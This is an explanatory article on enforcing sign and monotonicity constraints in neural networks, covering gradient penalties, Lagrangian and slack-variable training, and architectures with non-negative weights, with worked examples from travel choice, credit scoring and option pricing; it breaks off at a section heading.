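# Sign and monotonicity constraints on neural networks

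## What it means for a learned response to have the expected sign

Sign and monotonicity constraints specify the direction in which a model's prediction must move when one of its inputs changes. For example, a transport planner expects higher fares to reduce passenger numbers, and a lender expects borrowers who have missed more payments to be riskier. A neural network can fit a data set closely and still violate such expectations for some inputs. The first attempts to prevent this by restricting a network's weights date back to 1993, according to *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019).

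### Networks and input gradients

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into one or more outputs through a series of layers. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which models how people choose between ways of travelling, writes a layer as φ(Wx + b), where x is the output of the previous layer. W is a table of weights, which set how much each incoming value counts towards each outgoing one. The biases b are constants added to the result. The activation φ is a simple function applied to each value separately, very often the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The output of a relu network is a surface of many flat pieces joined at creases.

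Training sets the weights and biases by reducing the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers in the training data, such as the average squared difference. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

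The input gradient consists of the partial derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and so on. Each measures how the output changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. An ordinary training loss depends only on the outputs at the training points, so two networks with the same outputs there have the same loss, even if their input gradients differ.

### Slopes and order

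A sign constraint requires one of these partial derivatives never to be negative, or never to be positive. Monotonicity means that the output never falls (or never rises) when the input rises and the others stay fixed. In practice people have firm views about only some inputs, so the usual requirement is partial monotonicity. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, split the inputs into a chosen group x_α and a remainder x_¬α and require f(x_α, x_¬α) ≤ f(x′_α, x_¬α) whenever every entry of x_α is at most the matching entry of x′_α. Flipping the sign of an input turns a decreasing expectation into an increasing one, so the decreasing case doesn't require a separate theory.

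The slope condition and the order condition are equivalent. Suppose f is monotone increasing in an input. For any small step h > 0, the quotient (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h is nonnegative, so its limit, the derivative, is too. Conversely, suppose the derivative is nonnegative between a and b, with a < b. By the mean value theorem, f(b) − f(a) = f′(c)(b − a) for some c between them. Both factors on the right are nonnegative, so f(b) ≥ f(a). A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but along any line it consists of finitely many straight pieces. The change from a to b is the sum of slope times length over those pieces, so it is still nonnegative if every slope is. With several constrained inputs, the same result follows from raising them one at a time and adding the changes in f.

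Liu and colleagues state the equivalence for a region in which each input ranges over its own interval. This condition matters because if the region had a gap, the output could drop across the gap even though every slope on either side was positive. For networks with as many outputs as inputs, *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025) gives a matching result, in which every entry in the matrix of partial derivatives must keep its own required sign at every point.

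All of this concerns weak monotonicity, under which the output may stay flat but not fall. Under strict monotonicity, it must rise. A network whose output does not depend on the fare at all passes the weak test for fares in both directions, so a pass is no evidence that the network has learned any effect of price. A positive slope everywhere guarantees a strict rise, but a function can rise strictly without one, as x³ does with its slope of zero at x = 0. Feng and colleagues use similar terms slightly differently. Their strong regularity requires the probability of choosing an option to have a slope below zero in its cost. Their weak regularity requires only a slope below a small positive number ε, which admits flat responses and also very slightly wrong-signed ones.

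Monotonicity is easy to confuse with linearity, additivity, smoothness and causation. A monotone function need not be linear: eˣ rises everywhere, but at a changing rate. It also need not be additive, which means being a sum of separate functions of each input. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, take this additive form as their starting point for transparent models. The product x₁x₂ of two positive numbers increases in both but isn't additive, and an additive function such as sin x₁ + x₂ can rise and fall in x₁. Monotonicity neither requires smoothness nor follows from it, since relu(x) is monotone with a corner at zero and sin x is smooth but not monotone. Finally, a monotone relationship need not be causal. For example, a model's prediction of fire damage may correctly rise with the number of fire engines at the scene because big fires draw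 more engines, even though sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage.

### Where expected signs come from

In economics, the expected sign usually comes from the law of demand, under which people buy less of a good as its price rises, other things equal. Feng and colleagues apply it to travel, where a higher train fare should lower the probability of taking the train. Gupta and colleagues apply it to the extras that airlines sell alongside a ticket, and cite a similar expectation that a house with a larger total area should sell for more.

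The law of demand is an empirical regularity with exceptions. Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, subsidised staple foods for extremely poor households in two Chinese provinces. They found strong evidence that demand for rice in Hunan sloped upwards, and weaker evidence for wheat in Gansu. A model with a built-in downward slope would have been wrong about those households. Feng and colleagues accept that individuals can depart from the law and require regularity only in the aggregate.

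Credit scoring relies on a similar intuition, that the probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments, but Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, describes the constraint as normative rather than statistical. A scorecard in which higher utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) lowered the estimated risk would fail validation however well it fitted the data. On this view, a contrary pattern in the data doesn't justify relaxing the constraint. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from university admissions, where it seems unfair to pick student X over student Y if Y has the higher score and the two are otherwise identical.

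Norms of this kind can compare the effects of different inputs as well as specify the sign of each effect. Chen and Ye also want one more felony to raise the predicted risk of reoffending by at least as much as one more misdemeanour. For a differentiable model, this is a sign constraint on the difference between two partial derivatives.

Some expected signs come from physical law. The pressure of a fixed quantity of gas in a sealed rigid container rises with its temperature, and a model that predicted otherwise would be wrong. Monotone networks have been used in physics and engineering. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) describes one for modelling how materials deform, and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* applies another to classifying the decays of subatomic particles at CERN.

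A few signs hold by definition. The probability that a patient has had some event by time t cannot decrease as t increases, because a patient who has had the event by one time has also had it by any later time. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network for this curve.

A wrong sign in the survival curve is certainly an error. In a demand model it is probably an error, with a small chance that it is a discovery, and in a credit model it disqualifies the model either way. The data may violate a sign rule even where nobody disputes it. In an example from *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018), students each have 22 marks and a final grade, and student B gets a higher final grade than student A despite doing no better on any of the 22 marks. No monotone model can reproduce both grades, so a model that obeys the rule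 must have some training error on such data.

### One coefficient or many slopes

Checking the sign of a response is trivial in a linear model. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is β₁ at every input, so the sign of β₁ is the sign of the response to x₁ everywhere.

The multinomial logit, a standard model of travel choice and the benchmark in Feng and colleagues' experiments, is nearly as simple. It gives each option i a utility Vᵢ that is linear in the option's attributes, and converts utilities into probabilities by Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ). If the cost of option i enters only its own utility, with coefficient β, the slope of Pᵢ with respect to that cost is βPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). Pᵢ and 1 − Pᵢ are both positive, so the slope has the same sign as β for every traveller. An analyst will immediately notice a positive cost coefficient, and can then revise the model or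 look for a fault in the data.

Wrong signs are common. Kennedy (2005) collects many examples from published regressions in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* and treats each as a useful prompt to recheck the theory, the data and the estimation. Sometimes the mistake is a careless expectation rather than the coefficient. For example, a family room can lower a house's predicted price when the model also includes floor area, because for a given floor area it leaves less space for other rooms.

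A neural network has no single coefficient that gives the sign of its response to an input. A network with one hidden layer of relu units computes f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ relu(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ holds the weights into unit i and aᵢ is the weight out of it. Liu and colleagues write the slope in input ℓ as the sum of aᵢwᵢ,ℓ over the units active at x, meaning those with wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0. If x changes enough to switch a unit on or off, the sum gains or loses a term, and its sign may flip. The same network can therefore have a positive slope for one borrower and a negative slope for another. Averaging several trained networks does not reliably fix this. Feng and colleagues point to earlier travel studies in which irregular demand curves persisted after averaging.

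### A network that passes at every data point

One input and three hidden units are enough to show the difficulty. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5).

| Range of x | Active units | Slope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | first | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | first and second | 1 − 3 = −2 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 | all three | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 | rises from 0 to 1.5 |

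Suppose the training data consist of three points, x = 0.5, 2 and 3, with target values 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The network fits all three exactly, so its squared loss is zero. Its slope at each point is 1, and among the three a larger x never gives a smaller output. Any check of slope or order that uses only these points will therefore pass, even though the output falls from 1 to 0 between data points. The equivalence argument needs the slope to be positive throughout an interval, and a finite data set contains only isolated points.

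The data do not force the dip. The function g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 2) goes through the same three points, climbing to 0.5, staying flat until x = 2 and then climbing again. It never falls, and its loss is also zero, so the loss gives no reason to end up with g rather than f. (g is only weakly monotone. No strictly increasing function could fit these data exactly, because the first two targets are equal.)

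The usual summary statistic is the violation rate, the share of tested points or pairs of points at which the output moves the wrong way. For f it depends heavily on the test:

- With gradients at the three data points, the rate is 0.
- With gradients at points drawn uniformly from [0, 3], it is 1/6, because the falling stretch has length 0.5 out of 3. Stretch the sampling range to [0, 30] and the rate drops to 1/60, though the network is the same.
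- With random pairs from [0, 3], the larger input has the smaller output one time in four.
- Gupta and colleagues use a stricter measure, which takes each example, sweeps the chosen input over the whole range found in the training data, and counts the example as monotone only if the output never falls along the way. With a sweep fine enough to land inside the dip, all three data points fail.

None of these figures is a mistake, but a violation rate means little unless its author says where the test points came from. In training, according to *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), the choice of penalty determines where in the input space a network becomes monotone, and earlier penalties secured monotonicity only in a small volume.

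*DIM* (2025) proposes that, in a pair of real observations, the one with the higher value of the feature should ideally have a prediction no lower than the other's. This differs from monotonicity, which holds the other inputs fixed, because real observations usually differ in more than one input. The function x₁ + 10x₂ is monotone in both inputs, but it gives 11 at (1, 1) and 2 at (2, 0), so the observation with the higher x₁ has the lower output.

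Plots of one input at a time can also make a network look monotonic when it isn't. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, with a monotonicity penalty on four of its 13 inputs. For one defendant, they varied each of the four inputs alone, and all four curves looked correct. They then searched over combinations of inputs and found a second case that was no higher than the first on any of the four and identical on the other nine, but had a higher predicted risk. The curves had covered only four lines through one point, and the wrong slopes lay elsewhere. No number of spot checks can establish Tan's condition for a credit score, which is that the constraint hold exactly for every input and not just on average over a validation set.

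Modellers respond in one of three ways. Some use a soft constraint, which adds a term to the training loss that grows when slopes have the wrong sign. If that term were computed only at x = 0.5, 2 and 3, it would be zero for f and would not remove the dip. Others use a hard constraint, which restricts the network so that no setting of the weights can produce a slope with the wrong sign. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) does this by using the absolute value of every weight, which rules out the −3 in f. Others impose neither constraint and rely on the architecture, together with normalisation layers that recentre or rescale the values inside the network, to keep the response reasonable.

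## Penalties that discourage wrong-signed gradients during training

A soft constraint leaves the structure of the network alone and adds a term to its training loss. If the output should rise with an input x, the loss usually has the form

L = L_data + λ · mean of max(0, ε − ∂f/∂x),

where the mean runs over a chosen set of points. L_data is the ordinary training loss. The added term is zero at any point where the slope is at least ε, and below that it grows in proportion to the shortfall. If the output should fall with x, the modeller flips the sign of ∂f/∂x. Each further constrained input brings a term of its own.

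The weight λ sets the trade-off between a good fit and fewer wrong slopes. If it is too small, wrong slopes remain wherever they improve the fit. Raising it too far worsens the fit, and in the extreme the network can learn a constant output, which has no wrong slopes. When Gupta and colleagues let the monotonicity term dominate training on an artificial data set, the contour lines of the fitted surface went flat. The margin ε is zero or a small positive number. A positive margin penalises the slope until it is slightly above zero, so it can later fall a little without becoming negative.

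Whether the penalty has any effect can depend on the points where it is evaluated. For the example network, f(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), the penalty with ε = 0 is 0 at the three data points. On a uniform sample of [0, 3] it averages 2 × 0.5 / 3 = 1/3, because the dip has length 0.5 and its slope is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1 × 1 + (−3) × 1 = −2. Gradient descent on this penalty raises a₁, a₂ and w₁ and lowers w₂, all of which make the slope less negative.

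Some versions square the shortfall, which can prevent any finite weight from fully removing the violation. Suppose a model has a single slope s and a data loss of (s + 1)², so that the best fit is at s = −1. With the plain penalty λ max(0, −s), the minimum moves to s = λ/2 − 1, reaches zero at λ = 2 and stays there for any larger weight. With the squared penalty (λ/2) max(0, −s)², the minimum is at s = −2/(2 + λ), which is negative for every finite λ. Adding a margin ε fixes this, since the squared penalty (λ/2) max(0, ε − s)² gives a nonnegative slope once λ is at least 2/ε. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, give the general rule that the plain penalty can reach the constrained optimum at a finite weight, while the squared one generally reaches it only as the weight goes to infinity. They add that deep learning practitioners largely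 ignore this distinction.

### Pairs, sums and fitted lines

In an early version of the idea, *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) penalised falls in the output between pairs of inputs, without using slopes. (A hint is any knowledge about the target function beyond the training examples.) They drew an input x from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data, then created a second input x′ by moving one randomly chosen constrained variable by a random amount in the direction that should raise the output. The penalty was zero if the output rose or stayed level from x to x′, and (f(x) − f(x′))² if it fell. Neither input needed a label, because the penalty only compared two outputs of the same network.

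They derived this loss from Bayes' theorem. Under their prior, the probability that a candidate function is the best available one decreases exponentially with its average hint error E, as exp(−λE). The log of the posterior probability is then the log-likelihood of the data minus λE, up to a constant. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising a data loss plus a penalty, where λ represents how strongly the modeller believes in monotonicity. They chose λ = 5000 more or less arbitrarily, as a high value, and did not tune it.

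Their two data sets were small: 666 credit card applicants, and 345 patients whose daily drinking the network had to predict from five blood tests. They used 500 pairs per variable and averaged over 200 random splits of the data. On the credit task, hints cut the test error from 24.6% to 21.8%, compared with 23.4% for a network that stopped training early to avoid overfitting. The hint error on fresh pairs fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002 but didn't reach zero. Sill later wrote in *Monotonic Networks* that the method enforces monotonicity only approximately and can require a lot of computation. The only outside knowledge used in these experiments was that each variable's effect had some constant direction. They took the direction itself from the weights of a linear model fitted to the same training data.

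Gupta and colleagues moved the penalty to slopes at the training points, but they summed the slopes over all the constrained inputs before checking the sign:

Σᵢ max(0, −Σⱼ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ).

Slopes can cancel in this sum. If one constrained input has a slope of 3 and another has −1, the total is 2 and the penalty is zero, whereas penalizing each slope separately would give a penalty of 1. On census data with three constrained inputs, 85.6% of the examples passed the sweep test for education. On airline data, where price was the only constrained input, 98.5% passed. Cancellation may explain part of the gap, though the data sets also differ in other ways. The authors noticed that the monotonicity loss could shrink more for one input than for another. They had used the same weight throughout, and describe the choice of weights as an open problem.

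*DIM*, by Salim, Yu and Zhao, starts from the complaint that such penalties have no reference for what correct behaviour looks like. Its answer is a straight line. For each constrained input and each batch of training data, the method does the following:

1. It fits a line to the network's own predictions, with slope a = Cov(x, f) / Var(x).
2. It sorts the observations by prediction, from lowest to highest.
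3. For each neighbouring pair, it computes the rise in the line, a · Δx, and subtracts the rise in the prediction, Δf.
4. It squares the positive differences, adds them up and divides by the number of observations.

The penalty can be positive for a monotone curve that is not straight. Suppose the predictions follow x², giving 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The fitted line has slope 2, so between the first two points it rises by 2 while the prediction rises by only 1, which makes the penalty positive. The authors concede that the linear reference could introduce bias where the true relationship is convex or concave.

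A worse problem is that the penalty can be zero for a response that has the wrong sign everywhere. If the predictions are 2, 1 and 0 at the same three points, the fitted slope is −1. Sorting by prediction reverses the order of the x values, so the line and the predictions both rise by exactly 1 at each step, and the penalty is zero. As written, the algorithm penalises certain departures from a straight line, whichever way the line slopes, so it may smooth a network without correcting its direction.

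On ride-hailing data from Chicago, with four architectures and five constrained inputs, the best penalty weight in *DIM* lowered the mean squared error in 19 of 20 combinations, by as much as 36%. But this compares the best of five positive weights with a single weight of zero, so chance variation between runs would produce some apparent gains. That variation looks large. For the simplest network and one commuting variable, the error was 14.4 with no penalty, 12.3 at a weight of 0.2, and 21.0 at 0.4. The convolutional network's mean absolute error got worse for all five inputs.

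### Where to put the penalty points

Evaluating the penalty at training points takes the least computation and keeps the penalty where the data are, but it leaves the regions between and beyond those points unchecked. Uniform random points cover the whole input region in principle, but when there are many inputs, few of the points land near the data. If the training data fill the middle half of each input's range, then half of all uniform points fall among the data when there is one input, about one in a thousand when there are ten, and about one in a million when there are twenty. A penalty on uniform points may therefore have little effect at the inputs the model will receive in use. *Monotonicity Regularization* proposes using mixtures of training instances and random points to enforce the penalty over more of the space.

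Travel researchers have built their penalty points deliberately. Feng and colleagues penalised gradients in models of Chicago and London travel, and Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, generated pseudo-data, which are invented trips with no recorded choice. Each comes as a pair that differs only in, say, the train fare. They give three reasons for adding such points: a small data set gets bigger, gaps in its coverage get filled, and the penalty can reach beyond the observed range. (Their printed formula has a reversed sign and would penalise correct responses. The later version has it right.)

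Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo published that fuller version in 2025 under the same title. It places the points on an even grid, for example at every minute of travel time, and fills in the other attributes by averaging those of real observations with similar values. It also replaces the exact derivative with the change in the choice probability between neighboring grid points, divided by the spacing. Haj-Yahia and colleagues prefer this because exact gradients in deep networks can be extremely large or small, and because planners care about changes of several minutes or francs. Together the steps cover the whole range, but a dip inside one step can go undetected. On a grid at 0, 1.5 and 3, the example network has outputs of 0, 0 and 1.5 and incurs no penalty.

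They tested the method on 7,778 responses to a 1998 Swiss survey about choosing between the train, the car and a new service called the Swissmetro. The penalties covered all 18 effects of the three travel times and three costs on the three choice probabilities. To check the result, they varied every time and cost from 0.5 to 1.5 times its observed value and looked at the signs of the slopes.

| Network | Wrong signs, range over the 18 effects | Accuracy on test data | Average negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better) |
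|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 2.0% to 56.3% | 70.0% | 0.679 |
| Standard, with penalty | 0.0% to 9.2% | 71.4% | 0.688 |
| Separate utilities, no penalty | 0.9% to 12.5% | 70.8% | 0.686 |
| Separate utilities, with penalty | 0.0% to 0.2% | 70.8% | 0.694 |

The penalty removed most of the wrong signs with little loss of fit. In the standard network, an option's own time or cost had the wrong effect on its probability in at most 1.2% of cases. Wrong signs were more common in effects across options, such as a more expensive Swissmetro lowering the probability of driving. A likely reason is that the grid for each attribute follows a single path through the space of possible trips, while the test varied thousands of real trips. The network with separate utilities computes each option's score from that option's attributes alone, so if the own-price effect has the right sign, the effects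 on the other options do too, and six penalties are enough.

The penalised networks' results worsen less between training and test data, which Haj-Yahia and colleagues take as evidence that these networks generalise better. The gap shrank mostly because the networks fit the training data less well. On the test data, accuracy rose or stayed the same and the likelihood fell slightly.

They also estimated the value of time, which is what a traveller would pay to save an hour, on 100 simulated data sets where the true answer was known. The value of time equals the slope in time divided by the slope in cost, so a negative value means one of the two has the wrong sign. Without a penalty, 7.6% of the estimates were negative. The share approached zero at about λ = 100. The fit barely changed up to that weight but worsened sharply beyond it.

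No such threshold carries over from one study to another, because the weight depends on whether the penalty sums or averages over its points. Haj-Yahia and colleagues use a sum, so doubling the number of points doubles the force of the penalty. *GC-ART* (2026), which adjusts the brightness of images with a learned curve before a network classifies them, averages over the 31 steps between 32 grid points and gives that average a weight of 10. If the grid catches every dip, the average is 1/31 of the curve's total fall, so the weight on the total fall is about 0.3.

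### Why some violations survive

Haj-Yahia and colleagues see some benefit in the remaining violations. Someone who reads on the train may not mind a longer journey, and a soft constraint lets strong evidence override the expected sign. They suggest a smaller penalty weight for travel time and a larger one for waiting time, because hardly anyone enjoys waiting. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Violations also survive for reasons unrelated to evidence about travellers, and inspecting the trained network doesn't reveal which violations reflect such evidence.

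One cause is the penalty's own gradient. Once a slope reaches the margin, max(0, ε − ∂f/∂x) is zero, and so is its derivative with respect to every weight. Only the data loss then acts at that point. If a dip would improve the fit, the next training steps lower the slope until it violates the constraint again, which reactivates the penalty. Wiedemann and colleagues call this constraint drift.

The single-slope model shows this cycle when it is trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 on the data loss (s + 1)² plus a plain penalty with λ = 10 and no margin. While s is positive, each step lowers it by about 0.02. Once s turns negative, the next step raises it by about 0.08. The slope cycles through roughly 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, so about one step in five leaves it with the wrong sign. The exact minimum is at s = 0, but training never settles there. Smaller steps shrink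 the cycle, but training can still end on either side of zero. A margin of 0.05 would keep the slope positive throughout, but the fit would be slightly worse.

Wrong-signed gradients can also occur between the points where the penalty is applied, because a flexible network can change slope within those gaps. Wiedemann and colleagues observed this with a sinusoidal representation network (SIREN), which uses sine activations and can change slope over very short distances. The penalty loss became small on a fixed grid of 200 points, but violations persisted on a denser grid.

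### Lagrangian training

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed-weight penalties are often the wrong tool for problems with explicit requirements, and that deep learning should adopt proper constrained optimisation. Much of the attraction is that nobody has to guess λ. The Lagrangian method gives each constraint point its own weight, a multiplier μ ≥ 0, and adjusts it during training. The loss becomes

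L_data + mean of μ(x) · (ε − ∂f/∂x).

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity and the multipliers to increase it. A multiplier therefore grows while its constraint is violated and shrinks, but never below zero, while the constraint holds with slack. In the single-slope model with ε = 0, the solution is s = 0 and μ = 2, where the multiplier's upward pull on s exactly balances the data's downward pull. The smallest weight at which the plain penalty works is also 2.

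In principle, a multiplier can hold a slope at the boundary, which a penalty with no margin cannot do. In a network it often fails, for much the same reason that penalties do. At the solution, a multiplier can be positive only where the slope is exactly on the boundary, a condition known as complementary slackness. Everywhere else the multiplier is zero and the constraint contributes no gradient. Training also changes the slopes at many points at once, so a point with a zero multiplier can start to violate the constraint while the network adjusts to something else, and its multiplier then has to grow again from zero.

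The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty on violations. This steadies the alternating updates, but the extra term also vanishes once the constraint holds.

### A learned target for the slope

Wiedemann and colleagues' remedy is to give the slope a target at every point, including those where it is already positive. In ordinary optimisation, a slack variable turns an inequality into an equation: c ≥ 0 becomes c = s, with s ≥ 0. Their neural slack variable is a second network, s(x), which takes the same input as the first. Its last operation squares a number and adds ε, so its output is never below ε. The two networks train together on

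L_data + ρ · ½ · mean of (∂f/∂x − s(x))²,

where ρ is a weight. Suppose the slope at some point is 0.01 and the slack network gives 0.2. An ordinary penalty with a smaller margin would be zero there, but the matching term pulls the slope up towards 0.2. Where the slack is below the slope, the pull is downwards, though never towards a negative value.

The method works only because the slack network s has limited capacity. If s could represent any function, the optimal s would equal the slope wherever the slope exceeds ε and equal ε elsewhere. The matching term would then reduce to the ordinary squared penalty and allow the same drift. A small network can't fit the slope exactly, so some mismatch remains and continues to act on slopes that are already correct. Matching a smooth s also makes the slope of f smoother, which helps between grid points. In practice, the matching term measures the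 mismatch relative to the size of the slack, so that steep, safe stretches don't outweigh the nearly flat ones where drift occurs.

Their main test has one input, x, between −1 and 1. The target curve rises from about 0 to 4.1, falls by about 0.27 over the middle third, and then rises to 6.9. The fall is deliberate and makes the constraint conflict with the data. Each run had 100 observations with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The soft methods applied the constraint at 200 points with a margin of one millionth, and they then checked the slope at 10,000 points. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

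| Method | Average error on the training data | Points with a wrong slope | Worst wrong slope, averaged over runs | Runs with no violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.078 | 24% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.092 | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 2 |
| Lagrangian | 0.091 | 2.0% | 0.0017 | 2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.093 | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 73 |
| Neural slack variables | 0.096 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hard-constrained network | 0.085 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

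The penalty barely increased the number of runs without violations, but it made the violations much smaller, cutting the worst wrong-signed slope from 1.2 to 0.0003 on a curve that rises by nearly 7. A transport planner would never notice violations this small, but a lender whose rule has to hold exactly would still have a failing model. The penalty's margin was hundreds of times smaller than the typical worst violation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a penalty with a larger margin would have performed.

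On this task, the hard-constrained network had the lowest error of any constrained method. It also trained faster than the soft-constrained networks, taking 28 seconds compared with 45 for neural slack variables and 32 for the penalty.

With a SIREN as the main network, neural slack variables and the hard-constrained network were again free of violations in all ten seeds, with errors of 0.071 and 0.081. The penalty had violations in every run, the augmented Lagrangian had them in all but one, and the plain Lagrangian didn't even fit the data. The paper presents the lower error of neural slack variables as a gain in accuracy, but both errors were measured on noisy training data. With this much noise, the true curve itself would have an average error of about 0.080. An error below that means the network has fitted some of the noise, so the comparison doesn't show that neural slack variables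 produced a curve closer to the true one.

To test their explanation of drift, Wiedemann and colleagues used a task with no data to fit. The network had to satisfy a set of inequalities that separate safe from unsafe states in a small dynamical system. The penalty method satisfied them within about 2,000 steps, after which the weights stopped moving, as expected when no data loss opposes the penalty. The task also used a different network and different constraints, so the result supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause. The slack method was more fragile than the penalty method on this task. It succeeded at only three intermediate sizes with a sine-based slack network and failed at every size with a conventional one.

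The most practical application was to option prices. An implied volatility surface summarises the prices of options with different strike prices and expiry dates, and some surfaces would allow a riskless profit. Ruling that out requires, among other things, that total variance never fall as the time to expiry rises, which is a sign constraint. A single network was fitted to 251 daily surfaces for Nasdaq-100 options. The penalty left violations at about 0.05% of the tested points, and an augmented Lagrangian with a network in place of individual multipliers left them at 0.1% to 0.15%. Neural slack variables left none, including on newly generated surfaces, and had the lowest fitting error of the three.

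### Why a clean grid is not a proof

A network with no violations at 10,000 grid points can still have a wrong-signed slope between them. In the one-input test the points are about 0.0002 apart, and a narrow enough dip fits in the gap. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of x and is at least m at every grid point, then it is at least m − 0.0001K in between. The experiment's margin, a slope of one millionth at the grid points, would guarantee a correct sign only if K were no more than 0.01. The target's slope drops from about 12 to just below zero at the edge of the middle third, so any network that fits it well has a far larger K. In a relu network the slope jumps at the creases, so no such K exists.

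The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a grid with 200 points per input needs 1.6 billion points for four inputs. Wiedemann and colleagues had trouble with additional inputs when they required a function to be convex, which constrains its second derivatives, using a new set of 10,000 points at every training step. Neural slack variables passed the check in all five runs with two inputs, in three runs with three inputs, and in none with four or five. The penalty method failed every time. The researchers list the lack of any guarantee off the grid as a limitation of their method, and recommend a hard-constrained architecture as the default wherever a suitable one exists.

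## Networks that can only represent monotone functions

A hard constraint builds the expected sign into the network's formula, so the sign holds even at inputs far from any data. There is no penalty weight to choose and no grid to check. The oldest such formula combines non-negative weights with non-decreasing activations. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) credit it to Archer and Wang.

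### Why non-negative weights are enough

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). By the chain rule, its slope in input j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ · φ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) · wᵢⱼ.

If no weight is negative and φ never decreases, every factor is at least zero, and so is the sum. In a deeper network, the chain rule gives one term for each path from the input to the output. Each term is the product of the weights and activation slopes along that path, so no term can be negative. The biases can take any value because they are not factors in any term.

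The argument also works without derivatives, so it covers relu, which has no derivative at zero. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this version for a network with one input. If raising the input doesn't lower any value in one layer, it doesn't lower any value in the next, because that layer only applies non-negative weights, fixed biases and a non-decreasing activation. Repeating this step through every layer shows that the output doesn't fall either.

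Both versions need an activation that never decreases. Relu, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent meet this condition, but SiLU and GELU, two popular newer activations, do not. SiLU, which is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), is close to zero for very negative z, falls to about −0.28 at z = −1.28 and then rises. GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, has a similar dip to −0.17 near z = −0.75. A single SiLU unit with a weight of 1 gives −0.14 at x = −3 and −0.28 at x = −1.28, so its output falls even though its weight is positive. A network of such units may still be monotone over the range of its data if every unit's input stays to the right of the minimum, but the signs of the weights no longer guarantee it. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adapt a type of network that learns a separate curve for each connection,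 and replace its usual SiLU with relu because they need an activation that never decreases.

### Keeping the weights non-negative

Ordinary gradient descent would push some weights below zero. The usual solution is to train an unrestricted parameter v and compute the weight w from it.

| Weight w | Derivative of w with respect to v | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of v | 1 or −1 | w can reach zero, and rises again if v crosses zero |
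| v² | 2v | w moves slowly near zero and gets stuck at exactly zero |
| eᵛ | w | w never reaches zero, and large weights move fastest |
| Softplus, ln(1 + eᵛ) | 1 − e⁻ʷ | w never reaches zero, and large weights move at a nearly constant rate |

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* prefers the square to the absolute value on the grounds that a function that is differentiable everywhere trains better. This reason is weak on its own, because the absolute value, like ReLU, is non-differentiable only at zero, where the square has a zero derivative.

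An exponential or a softplus never produces a weight of exactly zero, so the network cannot fully disconnect an input. Weights can still get arbitrarily close to zero, and if exponential weights all shrink towards it, the network's output becomes nearly constant. *Learning to Bound* (2026) uses exponential weights to estimate upper bounds on the probability of the best explanation of some evidence, which should never rise as evidence accumulates. It keeps the output from becoming nearly constant by applying batch normalisation just before the output, without the usual trainable scale, because a negative scale would reverse the direction of the response. In 30 benchmark problems the network never violated the constraint, while an unconstrained network did so in 28.6% of the comparisons. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, suggest keeping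 the scale and passing it through a softplus, but do not test this.

### Decreasing inputs and free inputs

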